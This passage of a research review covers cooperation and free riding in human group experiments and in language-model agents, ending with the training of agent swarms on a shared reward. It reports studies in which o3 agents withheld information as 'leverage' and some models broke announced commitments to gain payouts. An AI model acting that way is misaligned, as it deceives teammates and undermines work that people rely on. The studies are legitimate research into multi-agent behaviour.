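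The weakest-link groups could have settled at any common contribution level, but they ended up near the bottom. They earned 52% of the maximum, and would have earned 50% by contributing nothing. Under the best-shot rule, one student giving everything would have produced full output with an average contribution of 25%. The groups contributed more than that but produced less than full output, because some contributions overlapped and in some rounds nobody gave the full amount. The lack of any way to settle whose turn it was mattered more here than selfishness or fear.

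This is the reverse of the ranking Hirshleifer expected, because the weakest-link groups didn't reach the best equilibrium. Pairs who can see each other's choices get much closer to it than groups of four who can't.

### Why large groups fall to the lowest effort

The classic evidence comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7. A student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 for each unit of their own. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

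The students' first choices of effort varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% were choosing 1. The researchers then removed the charge for effort, so that a high choice carried no risk. In the first round 84% chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the researchers brought the charge back, 84% of the students fell to 1 within five rounds.

Selfishness can't explain this, since every student would have earned the most if all had chosen 7. A recent run of almost unanimous high effort didn't protect the group either once a high choice became risky again. The groups reached an equilibrium, as theory predicts, but it was the one in which students earned the least.

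The payoffs explain why group size matters so much. Suppose each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worth the risk only if the chance that they all choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, the other person has to be slightly more likely than not to do so. In a group of 15, each of the 14 others has to be more than 95% likely to choose 7, so a student could be very confident in each of them and still be right to choose 1.

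High effort held up much better in pairs that stayed together. Crawford notes that most people seem to consider the highest effort a good bet in a small group but not in a large one. He also suggests that people in fixed pairs used their choices to influence what their partner would do next, which one member of a group of 15 has little chance of doing.

### How many people are selfish

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, measured the two motives more directly. Their participants played a summation game and a weakest-link game once each, in groups of four, with 20 units to divide in each game. In the summation game, every member received 0.4 for each unit anyone contributed. In the weakest-link game, every member received 1.6 for each unit of the lowest contribution. Each person chose a contribution and also stated what they would contribute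 at every possible level of contribution by the others.

Among the 81 people in groups where nobody could use AI, 12% were selfish under summation and would give nothing whatever the others gave, and 73% would give more if the others gave more. In the weakest-link game, 85% would put in more effort if the lowest effort among the others was higher. Most people's contributions therefore depend on what they expect from others. When they had to choose without knowing what the others would give, they gave an average of 9.5 units under summation, after predicting that the others would give 7.8, and 12.6 in the weakest-link game, after predicting 11.4.

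This would help explain why contributions decline in repeated summation games. A few selfish people give nothing. The majority, who match what others give, see the average fall and cut their own contributions, which lowers the average further.

A second treatment changed what people expected without changing the payoffs. The researchers told 80 other participants that they couldn't use AI themselves but that some members of their group might. Average contributions were lower, at 7.4 under summation and 10.4 under the weakest-link rule. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted a rise in the weakest-link game because people would trust AI-assisted colleagues to recognise the best equilibrium. Instead, participants expected an average effort of 9.4 from the others, compared with 11.4 in the groups without AI. The share who would match others' effort hardly changed, so contributions seem to have fallen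 because people feared that others would contribute less, not because their own preferences changed. Under summation, the fall in expectations was small enough to be ordinary variation between people, so the cause is less clear.

### Excluding the lowest contributor

A group can respond to free riding by excluding free riders. Croson and colleagues tested this by denying the lowest contributor any share of the team's output in that round. If several members tied for lowest, they all lost their shares, but if everyone contributed the same amount, nobody did. The forfeited share disappeared in some groups and was divided among the remaining members in others. The table gives average contributions over all twenty rounds.

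| Combination rule | No exclusion | Exclusion, share lost | Exclusion, share divided among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation (average) | 31% | 88% | 97% |
| Weakest-link | 22% | 44% | 77% |
| Best-shot | 35% | 99% | 94% |

Exclusion almost eliminated free riding in the summation game. An excluded student loses far more than they save by contributing less than the others, so even selfish students have reason to contribute. In theory, any contribution level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and in practice the groups' contributions rose to nearly the maximum.

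Under the weakest-link rule, any common contribution level is also an equilibrium, with or without exclusion. But simple exclusion had no reliable effect, with output rising only from 13% to 26%. The change between the first two rounds suggests why. Students who had contributed the least, and so lost their share, raised their contributions from 13 cents to 38. Those who had contributed more cut theirs from 37 cents to 27, and the largest cuts then determined the output for everybody. Over three-quarters of these higher contributors had earned less in the first round than the 50 cents they could have had by keeping everything, and exclusion did not compensate them for the money the free rider had wasted.

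Dividing the forfeited share among the others gave them some compensation. Their contributions then held steady after the first round, and output over the whole game rose to 61%. Croson and colleagues had not expected such a strong effect, and none of the equilibrium concepts they considered explains it. Groups may do still better when members can choose whom they interact with. Croson and colleagues cite an experiment by Riedl, Rohde and Strobel that gave people this choice in a weakest-link game. High performers excluded low performers, who then learned to become high performers too.

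Under the best-shot rule, exclusion made people contribute too much. Only the highest contribution counts, but nobody wanted to be the lowest contributor, so almost everyone gave their whole allowance. Output rose from 79% to 100%, but three contributions in each group were wasted. Reported efficiency rose from 81% to 86% only because exclusion lowers the maximum it is measured against. The reported contributions and output imply that a group's total earnings fell from about 8.9 times one student's allowance to just over 8.

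A designer could add exclusion to *u* × *H* by giving zero reward to the agent that does the least upkeep, unless all do the same amount. In the earlier model with four agents and health as the average, this would turn the single equilibrium at 0.2 into a range of equilibria that starts at 0.2 and includes the best level, 0.5. The range would also include levels so high that the agents neglect their own tasks. The designer would have to know which agent did the least, and couldn't tell from team health alone.

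### Letting one member divide the result

A manager who can choose which members to reward can exclude others without a fixed rule. In *The Team Allocator Game*, Karakostas, Kocher and colleagues (2021) studied groups of four in which everyone had 20 points in each of ten rounds. In the comparison groups, every member received 1.6 times the average, lowest or highest contribution. In the other groups, one randomly chosen member, the allocator, saw what each person had contributed and divided the same total as they liked, and could keep it all.

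With an allocator, the other members' average contribution rose from 9.9 to 15.0 points under summation and from 6.9 to 14.0 under the best-shot rule, although they would have contributed nothing if allocators were purely selfish and everybody knew it. Under the weakest-link rule, the average was 11.2 without an allocator and 10.2 with one, a difference small enough to be chance. These averages can be compared only within each rule, because the researchers made one member of every summation group contribute everything.

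The allocators mostly rewarded members according to what they had contributed. Under summation they returned an average of 1.42 points for each point contributed, and members who received the full 1.6 almost always contributed everything in the next round. Returns and contributions both fell towards the end of the game, which suggests some allocators had been generous partly to protect their future income. A selfish allocator would also do this if the other members weren't sure that the allocator was selfish.

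An allocator can reward people only from the shared account. Under the weakest-link rule, a single low contribution empties that account, so the allocator can't reward cooperation when the group most needs it. The lowest contribution was zero in 40% of the rounds with an allocator and in 24% of those without.

More cooperation didn't make everyone better off. Under summation, groups' average earnings rose from 27.5 to 29.7 points per person, but the allocators took 39.3 and other members received less than they would have without an allocator. Under the best-shot rule, members contributed to impress the allocator when someone else had already given enough, and average earnings didn't rise.

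### Bargaining over the result

Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games*, had more success with the weakest-link rule by spreading this power across the group. Their participants played ten games in groups of five, with new groups each time so nobody could build a reputation. Each person had 60 tokens, and the group's surplus was ten times the lowest contribution. In the standard version, the members split the surplus equally. In the bargaining version, the computer picked a member at random to propose a division, which took effect if at least three of the five voted for it. Otherwise the computer picked again.

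Contributions started at similar levels, about 35 tokens with equal shares and 33 with bargaining. They then fell towards zero with equal shares, averaging 17, but held steady with bargaining, averaging 38. People who bargained without seeing what the others had contributed did no better than those who split equally.

The divisions that groups agreed on explain this. When contributions were visible, each extra token a person contributed was associated with about 1.75 extra tokens from the surplus, more than the token contributed, compared with 0.6 when contributions were hidden. High contributors proposed the divisions that rewarded effort most strongly, and they made three-quarters of the proposals that passed. Low contributors tried to keep more for themselves.

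Theory allows this outcome but doesn't predict it, because almost any division can be an equilibrium of the bargaining stage. If shares are proportional to contributions, the only equilibria in which everyone contributes the same amount are at zero and 60. The participants don't seem to have foreseen any of this, since bargaining made no difference in the first game. They learned from the divisions they saw that contributing was worth the risk.

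If nobody contributes, a group still earns 50% of the maximum. Groups with equal shares earned 43%, less than if they had contributed nothing. With bargaining and visible contributions, groups earned 60%.

These results appear to conflict with those of Karakostas and colleagues, who found that allocators did not raise contributions under the same rule. Part of the difference is in the comparison groups. In Karakostas and colleagues' study, participants contributed 56% of what they had without an allocator and 53% with one. In the bargaining study, they contributed 28% when they split the proceeds equally and 63% when they bargained. A majority vote also restrains a greedy proposer. But the studies also differ in group size, payoffs and reshuffling, so comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered. The gap between the comparison groups is what one would expect from a game with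 many equilibria, where small differences at the start can lead similar groups to very different contribution levels.

Who makes the proposals matters too. When Baranski and colleagues let members endorse one another as proposers, contributions grew in half the sessions and declined in the other half. Final contributions were higher in sessions where members had endorsed high contributors. Making each person's chance of proposing proportional to their contribution worked better than giving everyone an equal chance.

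### Pledges and uncertain targets

Teams often don't know exactly how much shared work is enough. An experiment in Vienna examined this with 580 students in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens, worth €6 in total, and every token contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Every member also lost €15 if the group missed a target. Some groups knew the target, which was 150 tokens from the whole group under summation and 15 tokens from every member under the weakest-link rule. Other groups knew only that it lay between 100 and 200 tokens in total, or between 10 and 20 from each member.

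The students first made one choice without communicating and were not told the outcome. The researchers then put them in new groups, where each student announced a non-binding pledge and proposed a total for the group before choosing again. The table gives the average chance of reaching the target.

| Rule and target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, known target | 30% | 90% |
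| Weakest-link, uncertain target | 2% | 15% |
| Summation, known target | 30% | 60% |
| Summation, uncertain target | 37% | 50% |

Groups almost solved the weakest-link problem when they knew the target and could talk. Most of that gain disappeared when the target was uncertain. Even when each member's target lay between 14 and 16 tokens, the chance of success was only 46%.

The equilibria suggest nearly the opposite. Under summation with wide uncertainty, the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing, since one person's tokens barely change the chance of success. Under the weakest-link rule, every common level in the uncertain range is still an equilibrium. But under both rules, average contributions were much the same with and without uncertainty, though uncertainty led to more very low ones. With pledges and a known weakest-link target, 99% of students gave at least 15 tokens. With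 an uncertain target, 5% gave nothing, and in four groups out of ten somebody gave too little for the group to have any chance of success. Under summation, generous members could make up for such people.

Fear was reasonable here, because one selfish, confused or fearful person in a group of ten can ruin the result. Pledges helped largely by giving people a reason to expect more of one another. With a known target, 77% of students in the weakest-link game contributed exactly what they had pledged, compared with 52% under summation, where people can gain by breaking a pledge.

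The summation results might not hold in other experiments. In similar experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, uncertainty cut the success rate from 80% to 7%, and people gave only about half of what they had pledged. Their participants had played practice rounds first and may have learned not to trust one another.

This suggests that, under a weakest-link rule, telling each agent exactly how much upkeep is enough could matter as much as the size of the reward. If the health score drifts or an agent can't predict it, the agent is in the same position as the students with an uncertain target.

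### The games closest to the formula

*Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011) describes contests in which, unlike in the games so far, the payoff multiplies one quantity by another. Two groups of three compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning is its performance divided by the combined performance of both groups. A member's expected payoff is that chance multiplied by how much the member values the prize, minus the member's effort. This is the version of *u* × *H* in which the individual score *u* is fixed and the cost of upkeep is subtracted separately, with the member's value for the prize as *u* and the group's chance of winning as *H*.

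In each group, one strong member valued the prize at 60 and two weak members valued it at 30. Under summation, theory predicts that the strong member makes 15 units of effort and the weak members make none, because the strong member gains the most from each unit. In the experiment, both strong and weak members made significantly more effort than predicted. Aversion to risk or to inequality doesn't explain the extra effort. Sheremeta suggests that loyalty to the group explains part of it.

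Behaviour fitted the theory better under the other two rules. In best-shot contests, the strong members made most of the effort and the weak ones largely free rode. In weakest-link contests there was almost no free riding, and all three members made similar efforts, close to the best equilibrium of 7.5 each.

Another set of contests tested whether a team does better with one highly motivated member or several moderately motivated ones. One group had a member who valued the prize at 90 and two who valued it at 15, while its rival had the usual 60, 30 and 30. As predicted, the first group was more likely than its rival to win under the best-shot rule and less likely to win under the weakest-link rule. Under summation, the first group was predicted to win 60% of the time, but its rival was more likely to win because the moderately motivated members worked when theory predicted they wouldn't.

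For *u* × *H*, this is encouraging but limited evidence that members with a small private stake may still do shared work. The multiplication holds only on average, because a group either wins the whole prize or gets nothing. Also, having a rival group may strengthen the loyalty that Sheremeta describes, but a team of agents maintaining a repository has no rival.

Multiplication also changes the risk of choosing high effort. In the game that van Huyck and colleagues used, the lowest effort guaranteed $0.70, while a student who chose 7 could earn as little as $0.10. Under *u* × *H* with a weakest-link rule, an agent that does no upkeep sets team health to zero and is certain to earn nothing, so it can't earn less by doing some.

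A cautious choice can still earn more at higher levels. Suppose an agent chooses between an upkeep of 0.25 and one of 0.5. If its least active teammate is at 0.25, the higher choice lowers its reward by a third, from 0.1875 to 0.125. If all its teammates are at 0.5, the higher choice raises its reward by a third. The agent has much less at stake than those students did, so multiplication might prevent some of the collapse seen in large groups. This reasoning rests on the earlier model, and the experiments above don't test it.

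### What may not carry over to AI agents

Much of the cooperation in these experiments depends on motives that an AI agent might lack. People gave under summation when giving didn't raise their own earnings, allocators returned money they could have kept, and most of the Vienna students honoured their pledges. An agent trained only to maximise its reward would do these things only if its training had rewarded them, or if it had picked up similar habits from human writing.

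Differences between people are also a large part of the problem. In a group of ten strangers, somebody is likely to be selfish or confused, and everyone else knows it. A team of copies of one model varies less. Atella-Suri and Kube give an indication of how consistent copies might be. They described each game 100 times to each of two models to see what advice their participants might expect from AI. In the weakest-link game, Gemini 3 Fast recommended the full effort of 20 in 95 runs. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended zero in 81 runs and full effort in 11.

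If agents followed this advice and each run was independent, a team of four based on Gemini would all choose full effort 81% of the time. Replacing one of them with an agent based on ChatGPT would cut that to 9%. Full effort by everyone also becomes less likely as the team grows, falling to 46% with fifteen Gemini agents. The models were advising a person in a game played once, and neither had been trained in a team, but the results suggest that the mix of models could matter as much as the reward.

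Some errors in the same test fit neither selfishness nor fear. When Atella-Suri and Kube told the models what the others' lowest effort would be, ChatGPT still recommended zero effort at every level in 53% of runs. A selfish player would match that effort, because each matched unit takes 1 and returns 1.6.

Copies that know they will choose alike have a further advantage under summation. If all four agents in the earlier averaging model were certain to make the same choice, each would do best by choosing 0.5, the team's best level, instead of 0.2. But the agents would have to reason this way, and ordinary training leads back towards 0.2 because it rewards each agent for improving its own choice while the others' choices stay fixed.

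Under a best-shot rule, being alike makes it harder for agents to coordinate. If four identical agents all volunteer, three contributions are wasted, and if none volunteers, the job goes undone. If each decided by tossing a coin, there would be a 6% chance that nobody volunteered and a 69% chance that two or more did. The students in Valencia had trouble taking turns because they couldn't talk. A designer can avoid this problem by numbering the agents and assigning the job to one of them, though under *u* × *H* that agent would still earn less than its teammates.

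## How language-model agents play cooperation games without team training

A language model has habits before any team training, because it has learned from human writing and its developer has trained it to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers measure these habits by describing a game in a prompt and recording the model's choices.

A training reward changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the model may never read the rule behind the reward. Payoffs described in a prompt leave the weights unchanged, even when the model chooses badly. Games described in prompts can therefore show how a model behaves before training on a shared reward, but not how it would behave afterwards. None of the games here uses *u* × *H*.

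### Reasoning models and free riding

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a summation game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally.

Each round, agents also chose which of two groups to join, and they shared results only with that group. In one group, members could spend a token to give another member a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. The other group had no sanctions. The prompts set no goal. Agents could see others' past actions but couldn't talk.

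| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Contributed 5 or fewer | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
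| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other models and less than people, who contributed 18.3 tokens in the experiment the game copies. In one explanation, an o1-mini agent wrote that giving nothing earned it the most when there were no sanctions. A Llama agent wrote about raising the project's earnings and influencing what others did. All the models gave more rewards than fines, whereas people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward.

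This is weak evidence that reasoning itself causes free riding. The two kinds of model differ in many ways besides reasoning, and o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its highest setting also come from single runs.

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) provide a better comparison in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They tested 41 open-weight models, including several that can run with or without a thinking stage. Across six games, the thinking versions were not reliably less cooperative. On a scale from 0 (the team's best outcome) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), the estimated difference was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.11.

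The size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt also affect cooperation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three agents play ten rounds in which each either contributed 10 points or kept them. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and split the total equally, so a contributor got back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 of its own 10 points. An agent always earned more by keeping its points, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all contributed more often when the multiplier was higher.

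Agents contributed about 40% to 60% of the time at first, then less as the game went on, much as people do. Contributions generally fell faster and further when the prompt was in Vietnamese than when it was in English, although the payoffs were identical. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents to be selfish, all three models contributed about 2% of the time or less. These averages come from only six to ten runs per condition, but they suggest that when a reward is described in a prompt, the wording alone can change behaviour.

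Communication can help too. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* describes a game in which contributions yield no return until the group has accumulated enough of them. Groups based on Qwen2.5-7B stalled because agents free rode, while groups based on Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage. Precise numerical commitments raised cooperation much more than vague slogans did.

### The same models under all three rules

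Commitments are useful only if agents act on them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models do so in games that cover all three combination rules. They assigned every player a public announcement. Each model read all the announcements, then privately chose its action. They prompted each model to maximise its own payout.

In the summation game, each player had 5 tokens, and the group split 1.5 times the total contributed. In the weakest-link game, players chose an effort from 0 to 5 and earned 3 for each unit of the lowest effort, minus 2 for each unit of their own. The volunteer's dilemma is a best-shot game with a yes-or-no choice. Volunteers earned 0 and everyone else earned 1, but if nobody volunteered, each player lost 5.

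If the others do what they announced, an agent that wants the highest payout gives nothing under summation, matches the lowest effort under the weakest-link rule, and volunteers only if nobody else has. The figures below, for groups of three to five, are the published rates divided by the share of scenarios in which a change would have raised the agent's payout.

| Model | Summation: cut its announced contribution | Weakest-link: changed effort to its own benefit without lowering the minimum | Best-shot: switched when switching paid |
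|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| GPT-5-nano | 60% | 93% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 60% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44% | 42% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 33% | 72% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0% | 5% | 25% |

GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash free rode at almost every opportunity when contributions were added together, but never gained at the team's expense under the weakest-link rule. This matches what theory predicts for selfish agents and is the most direct evidence that the rule for combining contributions can change how much harm selfishness does. However, the announcements included information about what to expect from the other players, which removed much of the fear of low contributions that ruins weakest-link games among people.

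Qwen3-30B seems to have repeated the announcement attributed to it in the prompt, so its promise-keeping may not reflect cooperation. It never broke a promise under summation, and it kept nearly all its promises in the weakest-link game, even when more effort would have benefited the whole team.

The best-shot results rest on only 12 profitable switches per model, but they reveal a problem for teams of copies. When GPT-5-mini had announced that it would volunteer and others had too, it always withdrew. If four copies all announced that they would volunteer, each would rely on the others and withdraw, and all four would lose 5. Shi and colleagues tested one model at a time against fixed announcements, so they didn't observe this.

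Kumar and colleagues had models play one another in two groups of five. In their weakest-link game, each of the ten agents chose an effort from 0 to 10 and earned twice the lowest effort, minus its own effort. The agents came within 20% of the best outcome 64% of the time, compared with 2.4% in a summation game. People in groups this large usually drop to low effort.

The prompt may have raised effort because it included the statement that everyone would do best if all chose 10. An alternative prompt that left this out made almost no difference to average cooperation, but that average covers all six games, not just this one. Some small models also chose high numbers in every game. They put in nearly the maximum effort here, but took nearly the maximum from a shared pool in another game, where a high number is the selfish choice. Some of the high effort may therefore be a habit of picking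 large numbers. High effort also depends on the model, since Gemini and ChatGPT gave opposite advice in Atella-Suri and Kube's test.

Another of Kumar and colleagues' games resembles the plain product with a gate. Each agent draws up to 10 units from a pool of 200, and its quality is that number divided by 10. A group's output is the product of its members' qualities, multiplied by 1,000 and by the fraction of the pool that remains. If both groups produce at least 50, every agent earns 20 minus the units it drew; otherwise, nobody earns the 20.

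When everyone draws 6, each group produces 54 and each agent earns 14. If one agent cuts its draw to 5, its group's output falls to 46 and the whole team loses the reward. Everyone drawing 6 is therefore an equilibrium, as is everyone drawing nothing. On the scale from 0 to 1, the models ended up 0.16 closer to the best outcome than in the summation game, but 0.21 further from it than in the weakest-link game.

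Kumar and colleagues then had the same models write scientific reports in teams that shared a budget. Models that drew more from the pool in the product game wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. These are correlations across 41 models, so they don't show that a cooperative habit caused the better results.

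### When helping costs nothing

Free riding can't explain why an agent refuses to help when it would lose nothing by helping. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a game to test this case in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information, and each needs four particular pieces to finish a task. Agents can request pieces from others and send copies of their own without losing anything. An agent earns $10,000 for submitting a finished task and nothing for sending a piece. Each agent is instructed in its prompt to maximise the team's total revenue.

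A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits tasks immediately completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests or the answers. When they automated the requests, the agents still had to decide whether to answer, so a poor result suggested unwillingness. A poor result with automated answers suggested that the agents couldn't work out what to request or when to submit. The first three columns of figures are percentages of the simple program's total.

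| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | Change with a sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +10% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +191% |
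| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +20% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work but didn't share information. Its agents wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of their private notes, which supports this reading. One agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no trading. The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans.

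The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in normal play but completed far fewer tasks when the computer made the requests. The computer asked the listed holders for every missing piece in every round, so that many requests may have overwhelmed some agents that were willing to help.

The sharing bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. Plain instructions helped GPT-5-mini even more than the bonus did. Its output doubled when Yadav and colleagues told the agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once. Even an agent that seems unwilling to cooperate may partly need instructions on how to do so.

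Under *u* × *H*, sharing would raise an agent's reward without a separate bonus, but by less than the bonus does. If health is the team's output as a fraction of 204 tasks, an agent with 16 finished tasks gains 16/204, or about 0.08 of a task's value, when a teammate finishes one more. A task needs four pieces, so the gain is about $200 per piece, a fifth of the bonus. An agent that calculates its reward exactly would still share, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model would respond to a gain this small and indirect.

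### Coordinating from a group result

Agents that try to cooperate may still hinder one another. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and models in a game called Group Binary Search. In each round, every player submits a number, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't talk or see one another's numbers. After each round, they learn either how far the total was from the target or only whether it was too high or too low. The game ends after 15 rounds if the group hasn't reached the target.

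The task is difficult because every player responds to the same error. If a group of three is 30 too low and each player adds 30, the next total is 60 too high. People corrected about 77% of the error on average, while the models corrected about 139%.

Groups of two or three people needed an average of 4.3 rounds to solve the game when they knew the size of the error. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, needed 5.0, and Llama 3.3 needed more than 10. Llama rarely or never solved these games in larger groups. But when players learned only the direction of the error, small groups of models were often faster than people. So the models' main weakness was using exact information.

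People also improved over successive games and divided the work without discussing it. In groups of 10 to 17, 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players adjusting at once. No model agent did this. Copies of a model often submitted similar or identical numbers, and mixing different models didn't help.

Team health is also a group result, so it could cause similar swings. In the earlier model with four agents and health as the average, if nobody does any upkeep, each agent's best reply is an upkeep level of 0.5. If all four switch to 0.5 at once, each agent's best reply becomes zero, and they can keep alternating between the two. Smaller adjustments would bring them to the equilibrium at 0.2.

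*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest and worse in games that require coordination. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a bargaining game without communication, the larger of two open OpenAI models earned more for both players. Making the models reason for longer didn't improve the results.

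### Whether newer models behave differently

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, either player earns more by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Coordination scores were similar across models, but cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

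Cooperation has risen between some model versions and fallen between others. It rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but GPT-5.4, a larger and later model, cooperated 48% of the time. Upgrading the model in a team may therefore produce quite different behaviour from the same prompt.

Some of this cooperation depends on having more rounds to play. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth of ten rounds, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso places Gemini 3 Flash in the same group as Gemini 3 Pro. This fits Flash's free riding in Shi and colleagues' games, which each lasted one round. Cooperation could also drop at the end of a job when a team of agents is about to disband.

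Emanuel Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports similar results from CoopEval, a test in which six models play one another. Recent models consistently refused to cooperate in one-round games, with or without reasoning. Their average score was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (nobody cooperates) to 1 (everyone does). The average rose to 0.59 when the same agents met repeatedly, and to 0.80 when they could agree on payments that depended on each agent's actions.

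Not every model acts on selfish calculation, however. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put models in groups with scripted partners whose behaviour made every contribution a loss. All the models still contributed something, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. These models seem to follow fixed habits more than they respond to their teammates. All the models named in these studies had successors by December 2026, and since generations have differed, the successors may not behave the same way.

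### From stated payoffs to training rewards

Adding a bonus for sharing to the prompt was enough to change o3's behaviour. In Group Binary Search, Maini and colleagues told models to adopt consistent roles and adjust to the group, but most of the models took longer to reach the target.

Training had a much stronger effect. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B with a reward of 1 for keeping its previous number and giving a coherent reason, and a reward of 0 for changing it. The model almost never kept its number before training and almost always did by the end. The versions in between often solved the most games, because a group can't correct a wrong total if nobody changes their number. The reward didn't depend on reaching the target, so training kept reinforcing the habit after it stopped being useful.

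The model's starting habits would still matter under *u* × *H*, because training can reinforce upkeep only if some of the model's attempts include it. A model that gives nothing in every attempt, as GPT-5 seems inclined to do under summation, would provide no examples of upkeep to reinforce.

Under the weakest-link rule, starting habits could also determine which equilibrium a team reaches. In the earlier model, agents that all start with an upkeep of 0.9 and adjust gradually would come down to 0.5, the best level for the team, while agents that all start at 0.2 would stay there. Under the average rule, both teams would end up at 0.2.

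## What agents learn when they are trained on a shared reward

Training can overwrite a model's starting habits. The clearest evidence of which habits a shared reward puts in their place comes from the s3 swarms (November 2026), because Jha and colleagues trained the same small models on a shared reward and on individual rewards. They used two tasks, one that needs information from every agent and one that any agent can finish alone.

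### One reward for the whole swarm

A swarm here is four copies of one Qwen model. They work at the same time, with no leader, roles or turn order, and each has its own copy of the task. An agent can't see its teammates' reasoning, but it can message one or all of them, and it chooses whether to read the messages it receives.

Every agent in the swarm receives the same reward, which combines the success gate and the token discount described earlier:

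*R* = success × (1 − 0.25 × share of token budget used)

The discount applies only to teams that succeed, because charging failed teams too would reward a struggling team for giving up early.

Eight separate swarms attempt each problem, and each swarm's advantage over the group applies to everything its members wrote, from private reasoning to messages. An agent that did nothing useful therefore gets credit along with one whose message allowed a teammate to succeed. Jha and colleagues rely on the comparison between swarms instead of estimating who helped. Habits common to all eight swarms cancel out, leaving those that separate success from failure.

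In the version with individual rewards, agents can still message one another, but each earns a reward only when its own answer is correct.

### When every agent holds part of the answer

In the number task, each of four agents receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the swarm succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order. Sharing the numbers follows the weakest-link rule, because one silent agent leaves its teammates without a number they need, but submitting the answer follows the best-shot rule, because one correct list is enough.

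Before training, the swarms succeeded 1.6% of the time. The table shows their success on new problems after 200 rounds of training. The imitation method trained the model to copy everything that successful swarms had written, including redundant messages.

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 93% |
| Imitation of successful swarms | 35% |
| Individual reward | 13% |

Under the shared reward, each agent in about 80% of swarms ended up broadcasting its number exactly once. The share of agents that read their messages before sending their own number fell from 20% to 0.4%, and the swarms used only about 3% of their token budget. Under the individual reward, the share that read first rose to 48%, and by the end of training the least active agent sent nothing in 85% of swarms.

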